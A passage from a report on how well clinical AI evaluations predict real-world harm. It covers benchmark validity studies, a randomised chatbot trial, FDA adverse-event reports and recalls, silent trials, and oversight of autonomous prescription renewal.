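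Li and colleagues extend their method to samples drawn from a different mix of cases, provided the tester knows how the two mixes differ. A hospital might review one in ten night-time conversations and one in 100 daytime ones, then give each daytime conversation ten times the weight of a night-time one. The surgeon who chose the ClinEdge cases can't weight them this way, because nobody knows what chance each patient had of being chosen. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), whose cases are also a deliberate mix, warns readers not to treat their proportions as clinical prevalence.

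Capture–recapture also ignores how often each failure happens. In the example, the two teams listed 90 of an estimated 150 failures, or 60%, but this doesn't mean that their list covers 60% of the errors patients will meet. One frequent failure, such as the missed doses that both antibiotic teams overlooked, matters more to coverage than dozens that occur once in ten years.

To estimate how much a test collection misses in patient care, a hospital would have to review a random sample of real uses, including those that drew no complaints. It would have to repeat the review with a new sample after a major change to the model or the patients, because the estimate is valid only if both stay the same.

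### Why an incomplete collection is still worth running

An incomplete collection can still change a decision. Trillium, for example, needed only 40 critical chest X-rays to see that the software fell short. One grave failure can be enough to stop a deployment, or to restrict it by excluding certain patients or requiring a doctor to check every answer.

Small collections are good at finding failures that are common within a group. If a system fails on one in ten patients with a certain feature, 20 independent cases with that feature have an 88% chance of exposing the failure (1 − 0.9^20). If it fails on one in 100, the chance is 18%. A hospital with little time should therefore test the groups in which a mistake would do the most harm, and accept that it will miss the rarer failures within them.

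One alarming answer to an invented question may be a poor reason to withhold software that would help thousands of people when the case is far-fetched or doctors do no better on it. Before banning the software, the hospital should repeat the test, look for similar patients in its records and compare the software with current care. It can restrict the software's use while it checks, because a short delay usually does less harm than an avoidable death.

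After a repair, the hospital should test the software on similar cases that it has kept in reserve, because the developer may have fixed only the case that failed.

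## Whether test scores predict results in other studies

A hospital that has tested a fix on held-out cases needs evidence of the test's predictive validity before it can use the score to forecast how many errors its patients will encounter. Researchers have compared scores on medical tests with scores on other tests, with doctors' decisions in hospital records, and with the choices people make after talking to a chatbot. The link generally weakens as the comparison gets closer to real use.

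### What a convincing study needs

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, borrow two terms from psychological testing. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict outcomes measured later, and concurrent validity if they match an outcome from about the same time. One of their examples is a study of whether the suicide question in a depression questionnaire predicted later suicide attempts or deaths.

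A similar study of clinical AI would need several systems, because each system's test score and error rate provide only one data point. Even seven systems would be too few, because a correlation of 0.6 between test score and outcome (where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none) would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.93. With 30 systems, the interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.79.

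The researchers should also finalize the test scores before they see the outcomes. Otherwise they can adjust the marking until the scores match the outcomes, much as the Adelaide team could choose a threshold that worked at Stanford once it had seen the Stanford results.

The outcome has to come from real care, and the people judging it should not know the test scores. Such a study would have to be large, because serious errors are uncommon. Suppose one system misses 1% of emergencies and another misses 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 emergencies for each system.

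Finally, the scores and the results they are compared with have to vary. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested whether patients' survey answers correlated with clinicians' ratings of the software. It couldn't calculate a correlation for the medical safety of the software's pre-visit summaries, because every session got the top rating of 5. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines, so those scores barely distinguish them. On real-world laboratory scenarios, the same models scored between 0.182 and 0.447, and their ranking changed.

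A correlation also tends to be weaker when the models compared have similar test scores. If test scores and outcomes have a linear correlation of 0.59 across a mixed group of strong and weak models, the correlation falls to about 0.34 in a group whose test scores are half as spread out. A hospital choosing between three leading products is usually comparing a narrow group like this.

### Exam scores and "clinical performance"

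Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies and compared them with the models' scores on standard benchmarks. The best predictor was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on the US medical licensing exam. MedQA scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with what they call real-world clinical performance. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models. The average correlation between the medical benchmarks was about 0.79.

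Kim and Yoon also report Kendall's tau, which compares models in pairs. It was 0.52 for MedQA, which means that, ignoring ties, the model with the higher MedQA score did better in about 76% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

That would be a useful result if the outcome were performance with patients, but most of the outcomes were other written tests.

| Source of the outcome | Share of the 702 evaluations | Rank correlation with MedQA |
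|---|---|---|
| Board examinations | 16.2% | 0.76 |
| Quizzes | 22.8% | 0.66 |
| Frequently asked questions | 10.5% | 0.58 |
| Clinical vignettes | 38.6% | 0.54 |
| Other | 11.8% | 0.36 |

Board examinations, quizzes and vignettes made up 78% of the evaluations, and 66% of all the evaluations were multiple choice. Kim and Yoon write that vignettes and common patient questions closely resemble clinical practice. That seems to overstate the resemblance, since whoever writes a vignette has already decided which facts matter and written them down.

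The correlation is highest where the outcome is another exam and falls as the material becomes less like an exam. The pattern is similar when the evaluations are sorted by task. MedQA's correlation was 0.70 for diagnosis, 0.48 for the overall management of a patient and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text, which hospitals already use language models to do.

The result may also have little to do with medicine. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, correlated with "clinical performance" at 0.54, and scores on HumanEval, a programming test, at 0.52, about the same as for most of the medical benchmarks. The simplest explanation is that newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, so almost any hard test will rank GPT-4 above a small model from 2023. Such a test may still be unable to distinguish two strong models or identify the patients on whom a strong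 model fails.

Published results were also missing for 42.4% of the medical benchmark scores, so Kim and Yoon estimated these from the models' other scores. When they hid some known scores to check the method, the estimates were off by about 2 points on average. An error that small can still reverse the order of two closely matched models.

The average task included only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), and a random order produces a perfect correlation one time in six. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, so the overall 0.59 is more reliable than the breakdowns, some of which use fewer than ten tasks.

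The study does support a modest use of exam scores. A model that does badly on them will probably do badly on other written medical tests, so a hospital can use them to drop weak models early. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) similarly says that such benchmarks give an early signal but are not enough to show that a model is ready for clinical use.

Researchers in this field often compare tests with other tests. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) describes its new way of ranking medical models as externally validated, but all ten external measures were other evaluations of models. Chen and colleagues include correlation with real clinical performance in their checklist for a good benchmark, but they found that formal validation of any kind was rare. Only 21 of the 56 benchmarks they examined used highly realistic scenarios.

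### Safety scores and general ability

The NOHARM test, built from real consultations between doctors, measures the harm a model's advice could do, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know. In the December 2025 version, Wu and colleagues compared three NOHARM scores for 31 models with scores on five other benchmarks. Safety measures how much harm the advice avoids, weighted by severity. Completeness is the share of cases in which a model recommended every essential action. Restraint is the tendency to leave out actions of doubtful value.

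Three of the 15 pairings correlated significantly. Safety correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and at 0.64 with LMArena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers. MedQA's only significant correlation was with Restraint, at 0.51.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common, so GPQA-Diamond accounts for about 37% of the variation in Safety and LMArena for about 41%. A hospital that picked a model by either score would do better than chance, but neither score explains most of the variation in Safety. None of the five benchmarks correlated significantly with Completeness, which matters because most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

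NOHARM is itself a test, so these correlations show only that existing benchmarks are a poor substitute for measuring safety directly, not that NOHARM predicts harm to patients.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that even clinicians' preferences between answers were a poor guide to which answers were safe. This is compatible with the LMArena result, which might suggest that people's preferences are a fair guide to safety. Over thousands of votes, the more capable model tends to win, and capable models are somewhat safer on average. But a preference between two particular answers may depend on tone or thoroughness rather than on a dangerous sentence in one of them.

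A safety score may also apply only to the set-up used in the test. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports tests of 34 models on 200 radiology questions, for which clinicians had labelled the dangerous wrong answers. Each model was tested in six set-ups, including answering from memory, reading supplied evidence, and searching for documents first. The set-up accounted for more of the variation in every safety measure than the model family did. A hospital that tests a model on its own and then connects it to the hospital's guidelines should test it again with the guidelines connected.

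The serious errors in that study were concentrated in a small subset of the questions, which is a good reason to keep such questions as a separate collection.

### Comparing a benchmark with hospital records

Alaa and colleagues want hospitals to check benchmarks against their own patient records. A hospital could run the comparison on its own computers and publish only how well the benchmark did, without sharing its records. To show this is feasible, they matched each MedQA question to ten notes from a large academic medical centre, choosing notes in which the doctor's assessment and plan contained the same drug or diagnosis as the right answer. They then tested seven models on the questions and the notes.

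They report the first three figures for each model in the table below, and the last is calculated from those three. Llama 3, for example, was right on 48% of all the notes. It had answered 54% of the questions correctly and was right on 56% of the notes matched to those questions, so its accuracy on the remaining notes was about (0.48 − 0.54 × 0.56) / 0.46, or 39%.

| Model | MedQA questions | All matched notes | Notes whose question it got right | Notes whose question it got wrong |
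|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between MedQA accuracy and accuracy on the notes as modest, but across these seven models it is about −0.06, which is close to zero. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7, so a strong link in either direction is still possible. Removing GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the real notes, changes the correlation to about 0.18.

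Most of the models did much better on notes when they had answered the matching MedQA question correctly than when they hadn't. JSL MedLlama was right on about 49% of the notes in the first case and about 18% in the second. The researchers nevertheless conclude that a correct MedQA answer is a poor guide to how a model will do on similar patients, because each model did only slightly better on the notes whose question it got right than on all its notes. That comparison understates the difference, because the total includes the notes whose question the model got right.

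The total score did not help in choosing between these models, but a wrong answer to one question often predicted errors with patients who had the same condition. Some of the difference probably arises because certain diseases are easy to recognise in any format. The result is still encouraging for edge-case collections, which testers use mainly to find particular failures. It needs checking on real edge cases, because MedQA consists of ordinary exam questions.

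The experiment tests concurrent validity at most. The models read old notes and took no part in anyone's care, and their answers were scored against what the doctor had written, including any mistakes. A single search of the preprint server arXiv found no later study that repeats the comparison, but it could easily have missed one.

### When people use the chatbot

Patients don't type in a finished vignette, and they may not follow the advice they get. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). The trial is the largest user study of language models helping the public with medical decisions, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

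Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined they were facing a scenario at home, chose one of five actions, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The trial randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as a web search. Each group gave 600 responses.

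When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If the chatbot users named a relevant condition in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47%.

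Information was lost from user to model and from model to user. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all the conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer, probably because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of them were right. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

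Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to work out how much of the fall a better test could have caught:

| What the researchers measured | Relevant condition named | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the doctors' full scenario | 95% | |
| Model reads one message written by a user | 83% | 12 points |
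| Model has a whole conversation with a user | 64% | 19 points |
| User gives a final answer | 34% | 30 points |

A test that used patients' own words and full conversations could detect the first 31 points of the fall. The other 30 depend on what people do with the advice, so no test of the model alone can measure them. The split is approximate, and Raman and colleagues warn that the size of each step depends on the order in which they take the steps, and that the numbers may not apply elsewhere. By Bean and colleagues' own count, an average of about 69% of conversations mentioned a relevant condition, which would shift the split to roughly 26 and 35 points.

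Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam questions would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and, for each scenario, compared each model's score with its users' results. The exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons, and exam scores were largely unrelated to users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

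The researchers then replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. Test builders like this method because they can produce conversations without recruiting anyone. The simulated patients did much better than people, choosing the right action in 57.3% of cases and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. Their results also hardly varied. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none.

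More importantly, the simulated patients did not have trouble with the same scenarios as people. If they had been a good substitute, people's scores would have been about 10 points higher on scenarios where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher, a slope of 1. The slopes for choosing an action were between 0.20 and 0.33, though these may be a little too low because scores of 0% and 100% stretch the scale and flatten the slope. For naming conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not help predict which scenarios people would get wrong.

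The trial has limits too. Participants were paid £2.25 and weren't ill, and someone with a frightening headache may describe it more fully or more confusedly than they did. The scenarios covered mostly common conditions, so results for rare ones could differ. The researchers added the tests without human participants after registering their plan. The trial ran between August and October 2024, so it can't show how people would do with the much stronger models of 2026.

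The trial tested only three models, so it can't show whether test scores rank systems correctly either. They might not, since Command R+ named relevant conditions least often of the three when it read the scenarios by itself (90.8%) but most often in conversation (73.2%), though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Asking people what they think of a system can't replace watching what they do. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who decided which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers thought more highly of the notes they wrote with a language model's help, but they got no better at testing the right patients. In the visit-preparation study, nearly all the correlations between patients' survey answers and clinicians' ratings were between −0.3 and 0.3.

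### How edge cases affect the overall rate

Even an edge-case score that is perfectly accurate tells a hospital little about its overall error rate. In the Trillium test of chest X-ray software, sensitivity was 52.5% on critical findings and 75.2% on random films. Suppose that critical findings make up 5% of the abnormal X-rays at a hospital, and that the software detects 75.2% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is then

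0.05 × 52.5% + 0.95 × 75.2% ≈ 74.1%

The software misses nearly half of the critical findings, but this lowers overall sensitivity by only about one percentage point. If the company fixed the software to catch every critical finding, overall sensitivity would rise only to 76.4%. A manager tracking the overall rate each month could easily overlook either the problem or the fix.

The number of patients the software misses depends as much on the share of edge cases as on the score. Among 1,000 abnormal X-rays, a 5% share is 50 critical findings, and the software would miss about 24 of them. It would miss about five if the share were 1%, and about 95 if it were 20%. A hospital needs the share to estimate missed patients from the score, and it can get the share only by counting ordinary X-rays.

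Even when the share is known, a small test leaves the forecast uncertain. Trillium had only 40 critical films, and its confidence interval ran from 36.1% to 68.5%, so the number of misses, forecast at 24, could be from about 16 to 32.

A simple count also treats all misses as equal. In this example, the software misses about 236 of the other 950 abnormal X-rays, ten times the number of critical ones it misses. If missing a critical finding does ten times as much harm on average, the two groups cause about the same total harm, even though critical findings are only a twentieth of the abnormal X-rays. This harm ratio is invented, and a hospital would have to choose its own. But a weak correlation between an edge-case score and the overall error rate would not make the collection useless, because the score ought to predict errors among patients like those in the collection.

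### The missing link to patients

Two searches of arXiv for papers from June 2025 onwards found no study linking a system's score on an edge-case collection to later errors in individual patients. Such a study may well exist, because neither search used the phrase "edge case" or covered medical journals or the news. Kim and Yoon's correlations, and those of Wu and colleagues, concern general benchmarks or other tests.

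The closest evidence from real care comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of clinics in Kenya. It compares the severity of the software's warnings with the errors that doctors found in the same visits. The two corresponded, but the warnings came during the visits, so this doesn't show whether scores from a test run beforehand would predict errors. The doctors' grades are also an unreliable standard, because agreement between two doctors was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

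For image classifiers, a proper study looks feasible. Researchers could test ten products on one hospital's edge cases, publish the scores, and then run all ten on the same new X-rays at another hospital without showing doctors the results. If half of the X-rays are abnormal, as at Trillium, and 5% of those show a critical finding, 10,000 X-rays would include about 250 critical findings, enough to measure each product's sensitivity on them to within about six percentage points. Establishing the ground truth would be the hard part, because the radiologists will have missed some findings, and the researchers would have to check later scans and diagnoses to find them.

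A silent run measures the software's errors but not how doctors respond to them. A chatbot can't be tested this way, because what a patient types next depends on the chatbot's last reply. To test one, researchers would need patients with real symptoms and a doctor ready to step in when the chatbot misses an emergency. Once the doctor steps in, the researchers can no longer see whether the patient would have ignored the bad advice and gone to hospital anyway.

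## Errors recorded in systems in use

Regulators, companies and hospitals record what goes wrong after a clinical AI system goes on sale. These records are the closest thing to a list of the errors patients encounter, so testers would like to compare them with failure lists and edge-case collections. This is difficult because most of the records omit how often people used the system, and many errors are never recorded.

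### Reports to the American regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have contributed to. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. Individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

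Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products account for 594 of the reports (63%). A laboratory machine that identifies microbes grown from patients' samples has 319, most of them about misidentified microbes. A blood glucose meter that works with a phone app has 275, mainly about wrong readings. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in its own table the four largest product types account for only 776 (82%).

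None of the reports includes the location of the event, 298 have no date, and 610 omit whether the reporter was a health professional. The categories can also mislead. Both reports filed as deaths concerned users of the glucose meter, but neither gave any reason to think the meter was involved. In a report filed as an injury, a heart analysis by the company HeartFlow came back negative, and the patient later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow traced the false result to an analyst's mistake rather than to the software.

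*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports 489 adverse events for 36 of 691 devices, including 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes why such counts are difficult. Most regulators' databases do not tag devices that use AI, and one product may have different names in different countries. Researchers have to compile their own list of AI devices and search for each one, so two teams can easily arrive at different totals.

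Software updates also make error records harder to interpret, because a tester who reads about an old failure may not be able to tell whether the current version still has it. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology had received a new software version.

### Why reports give no error rate

Error rates cannot be calculated from MAUDE alone, because it contains only some of the errors and does not record how many times each device was used. Suppose one device has 50 reports after five million uses, and another has 5 reports after 10,000 uses. The second has a tenth as many reports, but 50 times as many reports per use.

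Reporting habits also skew the counts. Babic and colleagues point out that the two products with the most reports may lead because their manufacturers are the most diligent about filing them. WAVE, a platform that lets staff follow patients' heart monitors remotely, had only two reports, both of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Comparing reports about a device before and after a change also requires a count of how often it was used. In 2021, a unit of Johnson & Johnson added machine learning to TruDi, a system that guides surgeons during sinus operations. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had by then received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury over about three years. A rise in reports after the change would justify an investigation, but it could also occur because surgeons were using the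 system more often.

The errors most likely to go unrecorded are missed findings that nobody notices. A false alarm annoys someone, who can complain about it. But if the software misses a fracture and the doctor agrees with it, the patient goes home and everyone believes the system worked. The fracture may be found weeks later at another hospital, where nobody knows that software read the first X-ray. Staff who do suspect a device may still not report it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (2024) mentions people who don't know how to report and workplaces where staff don't usually do so.

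Suppose software misses 250 fractures in a year, doctors catch 200 of them, and one in ten of the remaining 50 leads to a report. The database then holds five reports for 250 errors. A tester who read only those reports would know little about the other 245 errors, including whether they had anything in common.

A report about one patient cannot reveal some failures. If software gives a healthy person an 80% chance of disease, it may be right, because 20 of every 100 people with that score should be healthy. The fault becomes visible only across many patients, for example if just 30 of 100 people with that score have the disease. Babic and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to send the FDA quarterly updates on performance and on changes in where and how people use their devices.

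### Recalls and missing validation

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report, because the company has accepted that something needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recalls. The study counts each device affected by a recall separately, so one fault shared by several products counts several times. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function caused another 44.

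Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. This figure overstates the proportion of recalls that come early, because many AI devices are too new to have had their later recalls. The researchers' survival analysis, which allows for this, estimates that 3.4% of devices have their first recall in the first year, 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two after that, so the yearly risk still seems to be highest at the start.

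Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43:

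| Clinical performance study in the FDA documents | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw rates differ by a factor of three. After adjustment for other device features, the hazard of recall (its rate over time) was 1.39 times as high for devices with missing information as for those with a study. Under the model, the true value has a 95% probability of lying between 0.84 and 3.52 (the 95% credible interval), so there may be no difference. Ren and colleagues still call this one of the most significant factors, because they required only an 80% probability that the hazard was higher. However, their method shrinks weak effects by design, so 1.39 could be too low.

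Whether a device included hardware mattered more. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices.

Neither study shows that testing prevents recalls. A company that pays for a clinical study may also write better software and check it more carefully. Widely sold devices have more users to find their faults, which might explain part of the difference for publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues saw only the validation reported in public summaries, so some of the "unvalidated" devices may have passed unpublished tests. A careful company may also recall a product for a fault that a careless one would ignore. Clinical tests would miss some faults anyway, since 27 of the 182 recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards.

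"Clinical study" is also a loose term. Ren and colleagues counted clinical studies for 56% of devices. According to HealthDay (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 2.5% of 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Most of the studies behind the higher figure must have been less demanding, such as running the software on stored scans.

In Ren and colleagues' study, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from any of 18 European countries. Some matches may have been missed because of differences in names, but a fault serious enough for a recall can still be absent from both sources.

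### Harms in randomised trials

Randomised trials avoid the problem of a missing patient count and let researchers compare patients treated with and without the software. Kale and colleagues set out to gather the errors and harms from all such trials of AI devices. They screened 11,913 papers and chose 423 for full reading. For each trial, they planned to record how often the software was wrong, whether anyone acted on the wrong output, and whether a patient came to harm. A trial that reports only harm to patients can look reassuring because doctors caught the software's errors.

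The researchers expected to finish their analysis in July 2024, but a search found no published results. The number of trials that report errors is therefore still unknown, though the researchers' preliminary searches suggested that many trials do not mention adverse events.

Older reviews found similar gaps. MobiHealthNews' *Few randomized clinical trials have been conducted for healthcare machine learning tools* describes a review in which no trial followed every item of CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for trials of AI. The trials often omitted any analysis of the system's errors. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022) cites a review of 17 medical chatbot studies, only one of which reported on patient safety. Both reviews predate the current language models.

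Even with complete reporting, a trial can be too small to detect rare harms. If a system seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that uses it for 500 patients has a 61% chance of including no such harm (0.999^500).

### The Epic Sepsis Model over time

Hospitals were already using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model widely when Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent validation in 2021. They measured an AUC of 0.63, well below the developer's figures, and staff had to assess about eight patients with alerts for each one who had sepsis.

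Epic built its sepsis model before COVID-19 existed. In the weeks after hospitals admitted their first COVID-19 patients, the share of patients who set off an alert more than doubled. COVID-19 can cause fever and fast breathing, as sepsis does. Even thorough testing at a hospital in 2019 could not have included these patients.

Epic has since released a second version. Its higher AUCs suggest a real improvement, but they are not strictly comparable with the earlier 0.63, because the AUC depends on how researchers define sepsis and which alerts they count. An alert can count as correct even if it arrives after a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Similarly, a classifier can score well on collapsed lungs that already have a chest drain. To find out whether the model helps, a hospital has to count the alerts that come before anyone suspects sepsis.

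### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test an assistant that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where only some clinicians had the assistant. Independent doctors who reviewed records of the visits found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

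The doctors who graded the visits often disagreed, but random disagreement usually makes two groups look more alike, so it is unlikely to have created the difference. It is less clear whether patients benefited, because their own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers also looked for cases in which the assistant's advice had caused harm and found none. If clinicians used it in about 20,000 visits, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one harm in roughly 6,700 visits. That bound assumes that clinic staff would have recognised and reported every harm. If they recognise and report only one in ten, the bound rises to about one in 670.

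Harms from omissions would be the hardest to notice. If the assistant gives no warning and the clinician misses a case of meningitis, an investigator will probably record a clinician's error. To count the assistant's part, someone has to review the notes and judge whether it should have given a warning. OpenAI's involvement in the study is another reason for an outside team to do that review.

### Running a system silently

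In a silent trial, a hospital connects the software to its live data but hides the output from staff, so care doesn't change. The hospital stores each answer and compares it with the patient's true condition once that is known. The trial can expose faults that a test on tidy stored files would not, because the software receives whatever the hospital's systems send, including late results, missing values and new image formats.

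In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe testing their model, which uses ultrasound images to predict which babies with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 in earlier testing but 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The team found that the babies' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

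A collection of difficult kidney scans would probably have missed the format problem, since its curator would have saved the images in the old format. A silent trial samples ordinary patients, so it will include few with any particular rare condition. A hospital can test for both format problems and failures on rare conditions by running its edge cases through the live connection used in the silent trial.

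Withholding the software's results from clinicians also raises an ethical problem. If the software correctly detects a collapsed lung that the radiologist missed, nobody reads the result while the patient gets worse. The hospital needs to decide in advance whether someone not involved in the patient's care will check the most dangerous findings and when that person may intervene.

### Checking six failures against the lists

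The table below compares six documented failures with the methods in earlier sections to judge whether those methods would have included them. The comparison is only an illustration and does not measure coverage, because the six are not a random sample, the hip-fracture result comes from a test at a second hospital rather than from routine use, and failures look easier to foresee afterwards.

| Failure | Kind | Would expert hazard analysis list it? | Would an edge-case collection contain it? |
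|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory machine misidentified microbes, apparently because of gaps in its reference library | Model | Probably | Only one built for microbiology |
| COVID-19 set off large numbers of sepsis alerts | Model, after a change in patients | Only in general terms, such as "a new disease resembles sepsis" | No, the disease was new |
| The hip-fracture detector missed a quarter of fractures at Stanford | Threshold | Perhaps | Not necessarily, but ordinary local X-rays revealed it |
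| WAVE did not send emergency alerts to the right staff | Data feed | Yes, if the team treated sending the alert as a step | No, such tests score only the model's answer |
| An analyst's mistake produced a false negative heart result | User | Yes, if the team included the analyst's work | Only if analysts took part in the test |
| A glucose meter user got a false reading from expired test strips | User | Probably | No, unless the test included the strips |

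Hazard analysis does better here than the test collections because it covers the whole process around the model. Its entries are still guesses about what a competent team would write down, and two competent teams overlooked missed antibiotic doses. The collections do badly because their curators give the model a finished case and grade its answer, while four of the six failures happened before or after that step, or in the choice of threshold.

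People report the errors they notice, such as an alert that never came or a reading that made no sense. They seldom notice that software has missed a fracture beside a screw, which is the sort of failure edge-case collections are meant to find. A poor match between error records and these collections is therefore partly due to gaps in the records.

### Systems that decide when to call a doctor

In January 2026, Utah and the company Doctronic began a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions by itself. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, call this "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which people monitor the system and take over complex or "edge" cases. They compare the doctor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a pupil appears at the office door. The patient's safety then depends on the system recognising that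 a case is unusual.

In a system that renews prescriptions, an edge case is a request the software should hand over to a clinician. Suppose a woman asks to renew a blood pressure drug that can harm an unborn child, and she has become pregnant since her last prescription. If the software has this information and renews the drug anyway, it has failed to recognise an edge case. If it never checks whether she is pregnant, the request will look routine, and making the software more cautious about unusual cases won't help.

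Goodman and Morgan argue that AI is much worse at expressing uncertainty than at passing exams, and that companies have little incentive to change this without pressure from regulators. Few medical benchmarks check whether a model can express uncertainty, so existing tests would seldom reveal the weakness. Software can also be too cautious. If it refers nearly everyone to a doctor, it is safe but brings back the delays it was meant to remove.

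A referral can also fail after the software has made it. Goodman and Morgan want studies of how much information to pass on and in what form, because the recipient can miss the problem if given too little or too much. The medical students who changed their advice after reading a summary instead of the full case show how much this could matter.

The handover rule also affects what the doctors can learn. Suppose 20 of 1,000 renewal requests need a doctor. The system refers 18 of them, along with 49 of the 980 routine ones. The doctors see 67 referrals, most of them unnecessary, and may conclude that the system is too cautious. The two dangerous renewals are among the 933 requests renewed without a doctor seeing them. If the doctors check a random 50 of those, they have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two. At that failure rate, they would need to check about 1,400 automatic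 renewals for a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous renewal.

Suppose the company then adjusts the system to refer fewer patients, and it refers 15 of the 20 along with 15 routine requests. Half of the referrals are now necessary, up from 27%, so the doctors will probably think the system has improved, even though dangerous renewals have risen from two to five.

Regulators may not hear about those five either. In the same month, the FDA relaxed its requirements for software that supports clinical decisions. Goodman and Morgan expect many tools that would previously have needed FDA approval to reach clinics without it. If a tool does not count as a medical device, its maker has no duty to report the tool's failures to MAUDE.
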